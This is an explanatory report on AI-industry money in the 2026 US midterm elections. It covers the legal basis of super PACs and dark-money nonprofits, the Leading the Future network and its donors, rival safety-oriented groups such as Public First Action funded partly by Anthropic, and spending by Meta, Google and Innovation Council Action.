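# AI industry money in the 2026 US midterms and the campaign to defend data centers

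## How can outside groups spend without limit on American elections?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), along with their executives and investors, gave money to groups that try to elect sympathetic candidates. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, put the total at over $180 million by late September in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes donors with different aims, among them Anthropic and the president of its rival OpenAI. On August 31, nine weeks before the November 3 vote, the nonprofit Build American AI announced a campaign to defend data centers, and President Donald Trump told communities the same day to welcome them.

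An AI data center is a large building full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The computers need a lot of electricity and cooling, and the biggest sites can draw as much power as a city. A developer usually needs a county board or city council to approve the use of the land, and a utility to connect the site to the grid.

A midterm election falls halfway through a president's four-year term. It fills all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 in the Senate, and so decides which party controls Congress. In 2026, 36 states also elected governors and most elected legislators. These state races matter here because states have been writing their own AI laws.

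Most of these contests have two rounds. Voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, which states hold between March and September, and the nominees face each other in the November general election. A few states put all candidates on one primary ballot. Where one party is sure to win in November, the primary effectively decides the winner. Fewer people vote in primaries, so the same amount of advertising money can have more effect.

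The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects campaign finance reports and enforces the spending rules. Under its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), one person may give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, or $7,000 in all. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $12.5 million in 2025 to a single group, Leading the Future, according to filings reviewed by the news outlet NOTUS (2026). That is nearly 1,800 times what he could have given any one candidate. Both the limit and the gift are legal because of two court rulings from early 2010.

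### Citizens United and the birth of the super PAC

American law has long treated giving money to a candidate differently from spending it on one's own message. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on individuals' independent spending. The justices reasoned that a large contribution can buy a favor, but an ad made without consulting the candidate is less likely to do so. A federal statute still barred corporations and unions from using their own funds on ads that called for a candidate's election or defeat.

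*Citizens United v. FEC* ended that ban on January 21, 2010. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a senator running for president, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand within 30 days of the 2008 primaries. Doing so risked civil and criminal penalties. The justices struck down the whole ban rather than deciding only whether it covered this film. As the FEC summarizes the decision, the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation or is rich, and independent spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." The ruling left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place and upheld the disclosure rules.

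Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, decided *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). SpeechNow was a small group that planned to run ads for and against candidates using only individuals' money. One supporter was ready to give $110,000, but the commission's draft opinion would have treated SpeechNow as an ordinary political committee, which could accept no more than $5,000 a year from each donor. The court reasoned from *Citizens United* that if independent ads cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a gift to a group that makes only independent ads, so the government has no reason to limit the gift.

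SpeechNow lost the other half of its case, so it still had to register, appoint a treasurer and name everyone who gave more than $200 in a year, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate. The result was the super PAC, a political action committee that can accept unlimited donations but must report its donors.

The right to spend without limit depends largely on how judges define corruption. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court said only that independent spending did not "presently appear" to pose the dangers of large gifts, which left room for later evidence. In *Citizens United*, it ruled out those dangers as a matter of law. When the FEC argued in *SpeechNow* that big donors get special access and grateful officeholders, the D.C. Circuit answered that this no longer counted as corruption, which now meant trading money for official acts. An investor may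 therefore spend millions independently to elect friendly lawmakers and hope they will be grateful.

The Campaign Legal Center regards this as the root of the problem and wants the whole framework overturned. It says super PAC money can decide who is able to run and what the winners support in office. Even if it is right, courts no longer accept influence as a reason to limit spending.

Corporate election spending has grown under the new rules. With four months left in the 2026 cycle, Public Citizen, a watchdog group that wants *Citizens United* overturned, had counted $517 million in disclosed corporate spending, Common Dreams reported in *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026). That was nearly a third of all such spending since 2010. AI, crypto, online betting and large technology companies together accounted for $294 million of the $517 million, and other industries accounted for the rest.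 The total excludes personal donations such as Brockman's.

### What each kind of group may do

The super PAC is one of several legal forms an outside group can take, and donors can use more than one at a time. The FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs* describes the hybrid PAC, which keeps two bank accounts, one for unlimited donations and one for limited donations that it may pass on to candidates. Hybrid PACs date from *Carey v. FEC*, an August 2011 district court ruling that the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026) cites as their basis.

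| Type of group | Money it may take | What it may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate committee | $3,500 per person per election; no corporate money | Run the candidate's own campaign | Donors above $200, and spending, to the FEC |
| Super PAC | Unlimited, including from companies and unions | Spend independently; no gifts to federal candidates and no coordination with them | Donors above $200, and spending, to the FEC |
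| Hybrid PAC | Unlimited in one account, limited in the other | Spend independently from the first, give to candidates from the second | Donors above $200, and spending, to the FEC |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Unlimited | Lobby, run issue ads and do some election work, as long as politics is not its main purpose | Yearly totals to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS); certain election ads to the FEC; usually no public list of donors |
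| State-level 527 group | Depends on the state | Work on state and local elections | Donors and spending, to a state agency or the IRS |

Section 527 of the tax code covers political organizations, including super PACs, but people usually use "a 527" to mean a group that stays out of federal races and so does not register with the FEC.

Of the forms an outside group can take, the 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" nonprofit, discloses the least. Build American AI is one. Much of the election money whose original donors stay secret, known as "dark money," passes through such groups. According to NOTUS, they can run ads that name a candidate and judge the candidate's record on AI, and if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," the group only has to make an annual filing with the IRS.

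The FEC can also treat an ad without those phrases as election advocacy if a reasonable viewer could not read it any other way. Any group that spends more than $10,000 in a year on broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate and air within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election must file a report with the FEC. For the November vote, the 60-day window opened on September 4. This reporting requirement does not cover online ads, or ads in any medium and at any date that praise data centers without mentioning a candidate.

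Money can also move from a group that names its donors to one that does not. In 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future gave $5 million to Build American AI. The transfer is public because Leading the Future had to report it, but Build American AI did not have to name its other donors.

### What makes spending independent

Super PACs can spend without limit on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines an independent expenditure as paying for a communication that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, without consulting or cooperating with any candidate or party. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not make them, and the ban on contractors, as written, would cover an AI company that sells directly to the federal government.

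The spender must state in each ad who paid for it and that no candidate authorized it. The spender must also report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours once the election is less than 20 days away. These reports often let reporters follow a super PAC's spending on a race almost day by day. The super PAC discloses its donors more slowly, in monthly or quarterly filings.

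If the spender does coordinate with the candidate, the ad becomes a contribution in kind, which a super PAC may not make. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a test with three parts, and an ad must meet all of them to count as coordinated:

- Someone other than the candidate pays for it.
- Its content concerns the election. An ad qualifies, for example, if it names a House or Senate candidate and runs in that candidate's district or state within 90 days of the vote.
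- The two sides have dealt with each other in a way the rules forbid. The candidate might have asked for the ad, helped to choose its audience or timing, or discussed campaign plans with the group paying for it. Sharing a consultant can count too, if the consultant worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and passes on what he or she learned there.

The exceptions are broad. Most of the prohibitions do not cover information from a public source, so a campaign can tell friendly super PACs what it wants by posting its preferred message on its website. A consulting firm can work for both a campaign and a super PAC if it keeps a written "firewall" policy between the two teams. A candidate may also answer a group's questions about policy, as long as they do not discuss campaign plans. An AI group can therefore ask a candidate about a national AI law and spend millions based on the answer.

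Enforcement was weak for at least part of the campaign. The FEC cannot hold hearings, make rules or enforce the law without a quorum of four of its six commissioners, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. On April 30, 2026, the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, noted in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that it had lacked a quorum for a full year, and urged the Senate to act on two nominees. The rules stayed in force throughout. Once it has a quorum again, the commission can still pursue old violations, and the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime.

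### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

Political parties could spend without limit independently of their candidates, but only a limited amount in coordination with them. For 2026, a national party committee could spend at most $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate. The limit for a Senate candidate ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million, depending on the state.

The Supreme Court removed those caps on June 30, 2026, by six votes to three, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. The plaintiffs included JD Vance, who was running for the Senate when the suit began in 2022 and was vice president when it ended. The Trump administration agreed with the plaintiffs, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer to defend the caps. The Democratic Party's national committees also joined the case to defend them.

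The dispute was about donors who might use a party to get around the $7,000 limit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that other rules already deal with this. Donors may not earmark a gift to a party for a particular candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend. Kavanaugh added that most states largely let parties coordinate freely, and that there is no evidence this has led to corruption.

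Justice Elena Kagan explained in her dissent that a presidential candidate can set up a joint fund with the national party and 50 state parties. One donor can write the fund a single check for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. Most state parties pass their share to the national party, sometimes the same day, and the national party can now spend it on the candidate's bills. In this case, a campaign had made its own ad and sent the party the invoice. Kagan argued that nobody has to earmark the money because everyone involved knows where it will go. The majority replied that a donor's expectation is not a corrupt bargain, relying on the same narrow definition of corruption that led to the super PAC.

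The ruling did not directly change anything for super PACs. A footnote leaves the limits on coordination by outside groups unchanged, though Kagan hinted that the Court might strike those down next. The majority did take super PACs into account, noting that PACs of all kinds raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle, compared with $2.7 billion for the parties. It blamed the caps in part for the parties' decline.

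In *NRSC v. FEC*, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden expected parties to attract more money after the decision but thought super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups would stay popular. AI donors have reason to prefer these groups. A gift of $12.5 million is far more than a party committee may accept from one person. A party also decides how to spend its money and spends it on its own candidates, whereas Leading the Future set out to back both Republicans and Democrats who supported a single national framework for AI.

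## Who built Leading the Future, who paid for it and what do they want?

Leading the Future, the super PAC that received Greg Brockman's $12.5 million, went public in late August 2025. In its launch release, which Georgia CEO published in full as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group called itself the AI industry's first comprehensive effort to elect friendly candidates in both parties and said backers had committed more than $100 million. That figure included promised money, and the super PAC itself took in $50.3 million in 2025.

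The backers named at the launch were the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (often written as a16z); Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; the investor Ron Conway; Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir; and the AI search engine company Perplexity. Leading the Future planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and to work across the country in 2026.

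Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman launched the group, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025). The firm had already masterminded the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, according to *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* in Transformer, a news site on AI policy. Transformer describes that campaign as full of misleading and false claims. California's governor vetoed the bill.

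Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was one of several people who advised on setting up the super PACs and their nonprofit arm, Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto as one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

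Vlasto is a Democrat who was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. He was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). The other leader, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican who was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee.

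### The crypto industry's model

Crypto companies and investors set up Fairshake to get friendlier laws from Congress, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), and supported candidates from both parties.

The size of the fund was part of the strategy. Candidates who knew that Fairshake had tens of millions of dollars in the bank had to consider what a hostile ad campaign would do to them, even if none ever came. Fairshake made the threat credible early by spending $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic representative who lost California's Senate primary to Adam Schiff. Later in the year it helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat and crypto skeptic.

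Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned crypto, which few voters cared about. Its ads against Porter focused on campaign donations. Viewers could not easily tell who was behind the ads, because a super PAC's name does not have to show which industry funds it.

Fairshake won almost all of its races, and according to Transformer, that record probably persuaded many other politicians to go easy on crypto. The record alone is weak evidence that the money decided those races, because Schiff was ahead of Porter in the polls and Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points. The effect on politicians Fairshake never attacked may have been larger, but it is hard to measure. The Congress elected in 2024 passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. It also made significant progress on a second bill that large crypto companies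 wanted.

The Campaign Legal Center says AI donors are closely following this model, and that oil and drug companies did much the same for decades. Brendan Fischer of the center told Transformer, in *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, that a few megadonors were pressing politicians in both parties to adopt the industry's agenda regardless of what voters wanted.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who co-founded the rival network Public First, doubted that the strategy would work a second time. Everyone has a view on AI, he told NOTUS, and "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it." Carson had an obvious interest in saying so, but AI does differ from crypto in this respect. A crypto super PAC could campaign on other issues with little risk that voters would bring up crypto themselves.

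### The parent and its arms

Like Fairshake, Leading the Future also uses separate super PACs for each party. It collects the largest gifts and passes much of the money to Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. This lets the network support a Democrat in a primary under a name that has never appeared on an ad for a Republican.

| Group | Legal form | Role | Disclosed transfers from Leading the Future, through June 2026 |
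|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Super PAC | Spends in races for or against Democrats | $20 million |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Spends in races for Republicans | $20 million |
| American Mission Florida | State-level political committee | Works in Florida | $3 million |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Runs issue ads and organizes supporters | $5 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favor data centers | Not yet active |

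The first transfers, in 2025, were $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. In the first quarter of 2026, the two super PACs received another $5 million each and the Florida committee received $3 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In the second quarter, the two super PACs received $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Building the Future came much later and ran its first ads in mid-October 2026.

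When Build American AI launched in October 2025, a person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring to press for federal instead of state regulation (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*). The $5 million it received from Leading the Future would have covered at most half of that, so either the super PAC paid for some of the ads directly or Build American AI had other donors.

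### Four people gave nearly all the money

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, a few days before its launch. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on September 12. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million on February 11, 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, lists these dates and amounts. News reports often credit the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz to their firm.

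Citation Needed counts $75.1 million raised by the lead super PAC, and the four account for $75 million of it. The tracker also lists $100,000 from an AI company. This is probably Perplexity, the only AI company among the backers named at the launch. Two other launch backers gave to the arms. Conway gave Think Big $500,000 on October 21, 2025, and Lonsdale's company gave American Mission $250,000 before the end of that year.

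Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it never came. The filings fit this account. Leading the Future had about $51 million at the end of March, transferred $20 million over the next three months and had $31.5 million at the end of June, which leaves little room for new gifts.

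In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here," and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time." He made no public announcement, and The Times revealed the message on September 30, five weeks before the election.

Employees had been objecting for months. Some saw the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them pledged more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credited the staff with the reversal, while Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Brockman's message supports the first explanation, since the only reason in the part the Times published is the distraction to staff. He had also said in May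 that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

Besides supporting Leading the Future, the Brockmans gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, as Gold reported for CNN in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*.

### OpenAI's statements about the group

OpenAI has consistently described the Brockmans' gifts as personal. In February 2026, the week its rival Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company would not make similar donations. He told CNN that OpenAI gave nothing to political action committees or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

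OpenAI went further on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations," and that no outside political group represented its views. The post came shortly after a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship.

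Transformer reported that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of the network's Build American AI, wrote in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say," though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

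No disclosed gift contradicts OpenAI's denial, and Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name for Brockman's money. Only Build American AI's donor records could settle this, and they are private. The part of the denial that covers the Brockmans is also narrower than it sounds. The couple provided half of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, and Leading the Future passed some of its money on to Build American AI. OpenAI confirmed that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was starting, which the June 1 post left out, and said that he had no current involvement.

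In the same post, OpenAI urged groups that campaign on AI to avoid astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous public movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on the social network X.

### A single national rulebook

The network mainly wants a national AI law that would replace differing state laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Most of the argument over AI preemption is about which of these Congress should choose and what federal rules should come with it.

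Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed in 2025, and NOTUS attributes both failures to opposition from members of both parties. House Republicans first put a 10-year ban on state AI regulation in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported such a ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, about eight weeks before Leading the Future launched. Republican leaders tried again in the fall through the annual defense bill and gave up in early December. Leading the Future and Build American AI spent $10 million on a campaign for preemption in 2025.

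Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, which stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, so the industry has a strong reason to care who sits in Congress.

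The first argument for a single rulebook is cost. A company usually offers the same AI model in every state, so 50 sets of rules could mean 50 sets of reports and legal reviews. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that this would slow development and give China an advantage. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that with the wrong policies the country would "risk ceding the future of AI."

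Another argument is about competition between American companies. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, explains that investors on this side believe regulation protects companies that are already large. A large company can afford lawyers in every state, and a start-up often cannot. The argument may still be right, but Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in it because the firm makes its money by investing in start-ups.

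Moffatt and Vlasto deny that they oppose all rules. They said at the launch that they wanted "sensible guardrails," according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. Some of their endorsements support that claim. In May 2026, they endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needs regulation, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

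The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much they differ, and two of the most important have become more alike. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, that was stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul then had lawmakers weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's. The argument about China holds only if state rules would slow American companies enough to matter in the competition. The launch release asserts this danger but does not estimate its size.

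Opponents reply that preemption without strong federal rules would leave people with neither state nor federal protection. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. The 10-year ban is the best evidence for this view because it would have blocked state regulation without adding any federal AI rules. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's House AI commission, told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing." He added that many Democrats had recently backed a bill on children's online safety that used a federal privacy standard as a floor.

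Few of the people CNBC interviewed rejected a national law outright. Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach," and Vlasto said his group did not oppose state laws as such. They disagree about how much a federal law must contain before it replaces state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do."

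Leading the Future softened its position on state laws during 2026. It had spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version, but it endorsed the final act. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI bill, after it had passed and shortly after OpenAI endorsed it. Lehane wanted laws like these to become the model for federal law, an idea he called "reverse federalism." A group can therefore support these state laws and still want federal law to preempt them later, provided the federal standard is about as strict.

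Andreessen Horowitz had not moved in the same way. Another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Transformer expected Leading the Future to have trouble pleasing both camps as the election approached. But by then the camps were no longer equal donors. Andreessen and Horowitz had given two-thirds of the super PAC's money, and the Brockmans had stopped giving.

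## Which other AI groups spent on the midterms?

Public First Action became an organized opponent of Leading the Future within three months of that group's launch. Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. Carson leads its super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart leads its super PAC for Republicans, Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. A third super PAC, Public First, runs no election ads and passes money to the other two.

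This network's money starts in a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors and ends up in super PACs, while money in Leading the Future's network moves in the opposite direction.

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the group, it listed the policies they both wanted. Developers of the most powerful models would have to show the public how they manage risks. The government would restrict exports of AI chips to rival countries and write targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Congress would pass a strong federal framework and leave state laws alone unless it enacted stronger safeguards.

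### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, gave Public First Action $20 million twice. It announced the first gift on February 12, 2026. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced "an additional $20 million" and put its total support at $40 million. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), published July 22, also treats the second gift as an addition to the first.

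Anthropic's announcement of the first gift did not mention any restriction, and many people assumed the money would pay for election ads. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported in February that the company would spend it backing candidates. In April, a spokesperson said the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The July statement described a wider bar that covers both gifts and applies to state and local races as well as federal ones.

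Public First Action may still use Anthropic's money for public education and policy work. If that money covers polling and policy staff, the group can put more of its other donors' money into super PACs. Some of its permitted ads also come close to campaigning. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that the group spent about $100,000 on an ad praising Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat. Outsiders cannot tell whose money paid for the ad.

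Public First Action's other donors matter more to the election than Anthropic does. By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of the total. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million directly from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). If Public First Action respected Anthropic's restriction, that $15.4 million came from donors it has not named.

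Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement in the spring, when the sum was at least $5.5 million. It noted that a group demanding transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors, while Leading the Future named the people who paid for its election ads. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, told Transformer that the setup "seems pretty standard." The arrangement is common, but voters cannot find out who paid for most of the network's largest campaign.

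### Dario Amodei's $1 million

Anthropic's restriction does not apply to its employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC on May 4. Five other Anthropic employees gave it more than $2 million in the same quarter, the Washington Examiner reported. By the end of September, Anthropic's staff had given $3.2 million of the $4.9 million the super PAC had raised, according to Transformer.

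Much of this money probably went to supporting Alex Bores, who lost his New York primary on June 23. Axios reported that the super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That PAC spent about $15 million of its $18.5 million supporting Bores. The filing that revealed Amodei's gift came out on July 15, three weeks after the vote.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic says its money stays out of elections, while a top executive gives personally. The amounts are very different, since the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million. Anthropic also registered a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it can donate directly to candidates in both parties.

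### Is Anthropic paying to shape its own regulation?

Critics say that Anthropic, like the donors to Leading the Future, is spending to get rules that suit its business. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, 404 Media reported.

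Anthropic replied in its February announcement that the policies were not for its own benefit, because effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols.

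That threshold is a good answer to the complaint that safety rules would crush small start-ups, but a weaker one to Lewis's argument, because Anthropic's main competitors are large. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results would have less to change under a law requiring both than a rival that does neither. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), both of which would hold back Chinese competitors.

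Other parts of its program would burden Anthropic itself. In July it called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company seeking only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for a power that could stop its own products. Anthropic may believe what it says about the risks and also expect to do well under the rules it proposes.

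### Other groups that favored safeguards

Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, started a super PAC called You Can Push Back to support Bores. It planned to spend $3.5 million, according to *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026), and spent $3.3 million, according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (KERA News, 2026). Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz are both top donors to Fairshake, so people who had been allies on crypto were paying for opposing ads about Bores.

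Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, began donating to candidates in both parties after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He told Curi that he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had too much influence on candidates' positions.

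Dream NYC, another super PAC in the Bores race, drew its money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, according to Gage. Transformer reported that the PAC's close ties to the Bores campaign led a government accountability group to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

Unlike Public First, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together set out to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who took it. Gage calls them "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Its backers include some OpenAI employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

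Guardrails Alliance was willing to oppose Democrats, including Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. Some Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI, Curi reported.

On the industry's side, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative ally of Leading the Future, spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, according to Gage's figures.

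### Meta and Google in the states

Meta concentrated on state governments. In the fall of 2025, according to Moore, it pledged $65 million to support state candidates who shared its views and announced two groups, a California super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and a national 527 group called the American Technology Excellence Project. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta put company money directly into groups that work to elect candidates.

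Meta wants federal law to override state AI laws, but it has reason to influence the states while those laws remain in force. Totals based only on FEC filings omit most of its state committees' spending.

Meta's groups had spent $1.9 million by late June, about 3 percent of what the company had pledged. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, reported that $45 million of the pledge was for the national group and $20 million for the California one, and listed both as dormant at that time. Two smaller committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, were already active.

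KERA News reported in August that Google and Meta also jointly fund a super PAC that works on races for California's legislature. The two companies compete in AI and advertising, but both are based in California and have to follow the AI laws its legislature writes.

### Innovation Council Action and its missing $100 million

Innovation Council Action launched at the end of March 2026, promising to spend $100 million on the midterms in support of Trump's AI agenda. Its leader, Taylor Budowich, had been a White House deputy chief of staff and had run MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC. The White House had reportedly disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats. In Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, Budowich said his group would support policymakers "who stand with the president" and hold others accountable.

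The group wants a single set of federal AI rules and faster data center construction, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. It planned to use a scorecard to decide whom to fund, and its top-rated lawmakers included a Democrat, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware. It is a 501(c)(4), and Budowich did not plan to name its donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found web pages the group had since taken down that called concerns about job losses, data center energy use and AI safety "hoaxes."

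Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group as of mid-June in federal and state records or in the ad libraries of Meta and Google. A related committee, Innovation Council PAC, had filed to shut down on April 30 without raising or spending money. A YouTube video from the group praising American AI companies had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports of the group's spending plans were still accurate and that the plans had never involved Innovation Council PAC.

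The group could have spent money later, or on lobbying and issue ads that it does not have to report to the FEC. But Gage, writing three days after the election, did not list it among the industry groups that had spent on candidates. The $100 million is best treated as a promise, since the group has no known election spending.

| Group | Main funders | Vehicle | Aim | Level of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
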